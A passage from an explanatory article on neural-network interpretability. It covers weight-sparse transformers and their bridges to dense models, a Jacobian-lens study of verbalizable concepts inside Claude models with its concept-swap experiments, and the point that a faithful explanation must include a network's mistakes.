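Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes its circuits easier to read but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has more readable circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.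 Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the team had chosen three that looked simple.

The researchers hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. In a first test, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. They changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

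A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This result is encouraging but concerns only single weights. As with the cellular automata, people can understand every local rule without understanding what many of them do together.

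### The words inside a larger model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied much more capable models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked only for concepts that a model could put into words, even if it didn't output those words at the time.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what happens to the final layer when an activation in an earlier layer changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

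J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the list of activations at one position in that layer, and h_final is the list at the same or a later position in the final layer. The average covers 1,000 texts. They multiply an activation by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual output step, which gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce. Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. If a change raises the score of a word by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another, its average effect is zero, so the lens won't show it.

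When Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", although this word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the model's internal values for "spider" and "ant" and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

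The readable words never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations, but they had a large influence on reasoning. In another test, with 90 questions, the researchers split the model's representation of each intermediate concept into a readable part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping only the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the remainder from affecting the readable part in later layers.

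However, finding a word with the lens doesn't prove that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Although the lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, the model must have some other way of keeping to the right language when it continues a passage.

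The 10% measures how much the activations vary, and the 70% measures how often one kind of experiment works on one kind of question, so none of these percentages is the share of the model that people understand. The lens identifies the word "spider" but doesn't show how the model got there from a description of an animal that spins webs. It is also limited to single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several words to name.

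Hugging Face's independent article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) relate the results to their theory of consciousness, in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and their findings about its computation don't depend on the answer.

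### Explaining a network's mistakes

An accurate explanation of a network has to include the network's mistakes, even though a good model of the world should avoid them. The correct way to count nested brackets is to add 1 for every opening bracket and subtract 1 for every closing bracket, but the sparse model takes an average instead. Gao and colleagues explain the model well because they describe this poor method and predict when it will fail.

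Similarly, if researchers had traced a path from asthma to a lower risk of death inside the pneumonia networks of the 1990s, they would have found a dangerous fault but not learned why the data contained that pattern.

A network could also contain a good model of the thing it predicts. Suppose researchers trained one on water levels in a draining tank and found that it calculated the square root of the level, as Torricelli's law requires. They could confirm this by changing that value inside the network and watching the prediction change. They would have to measure the tank itself to find out whether its outflow follows the law.
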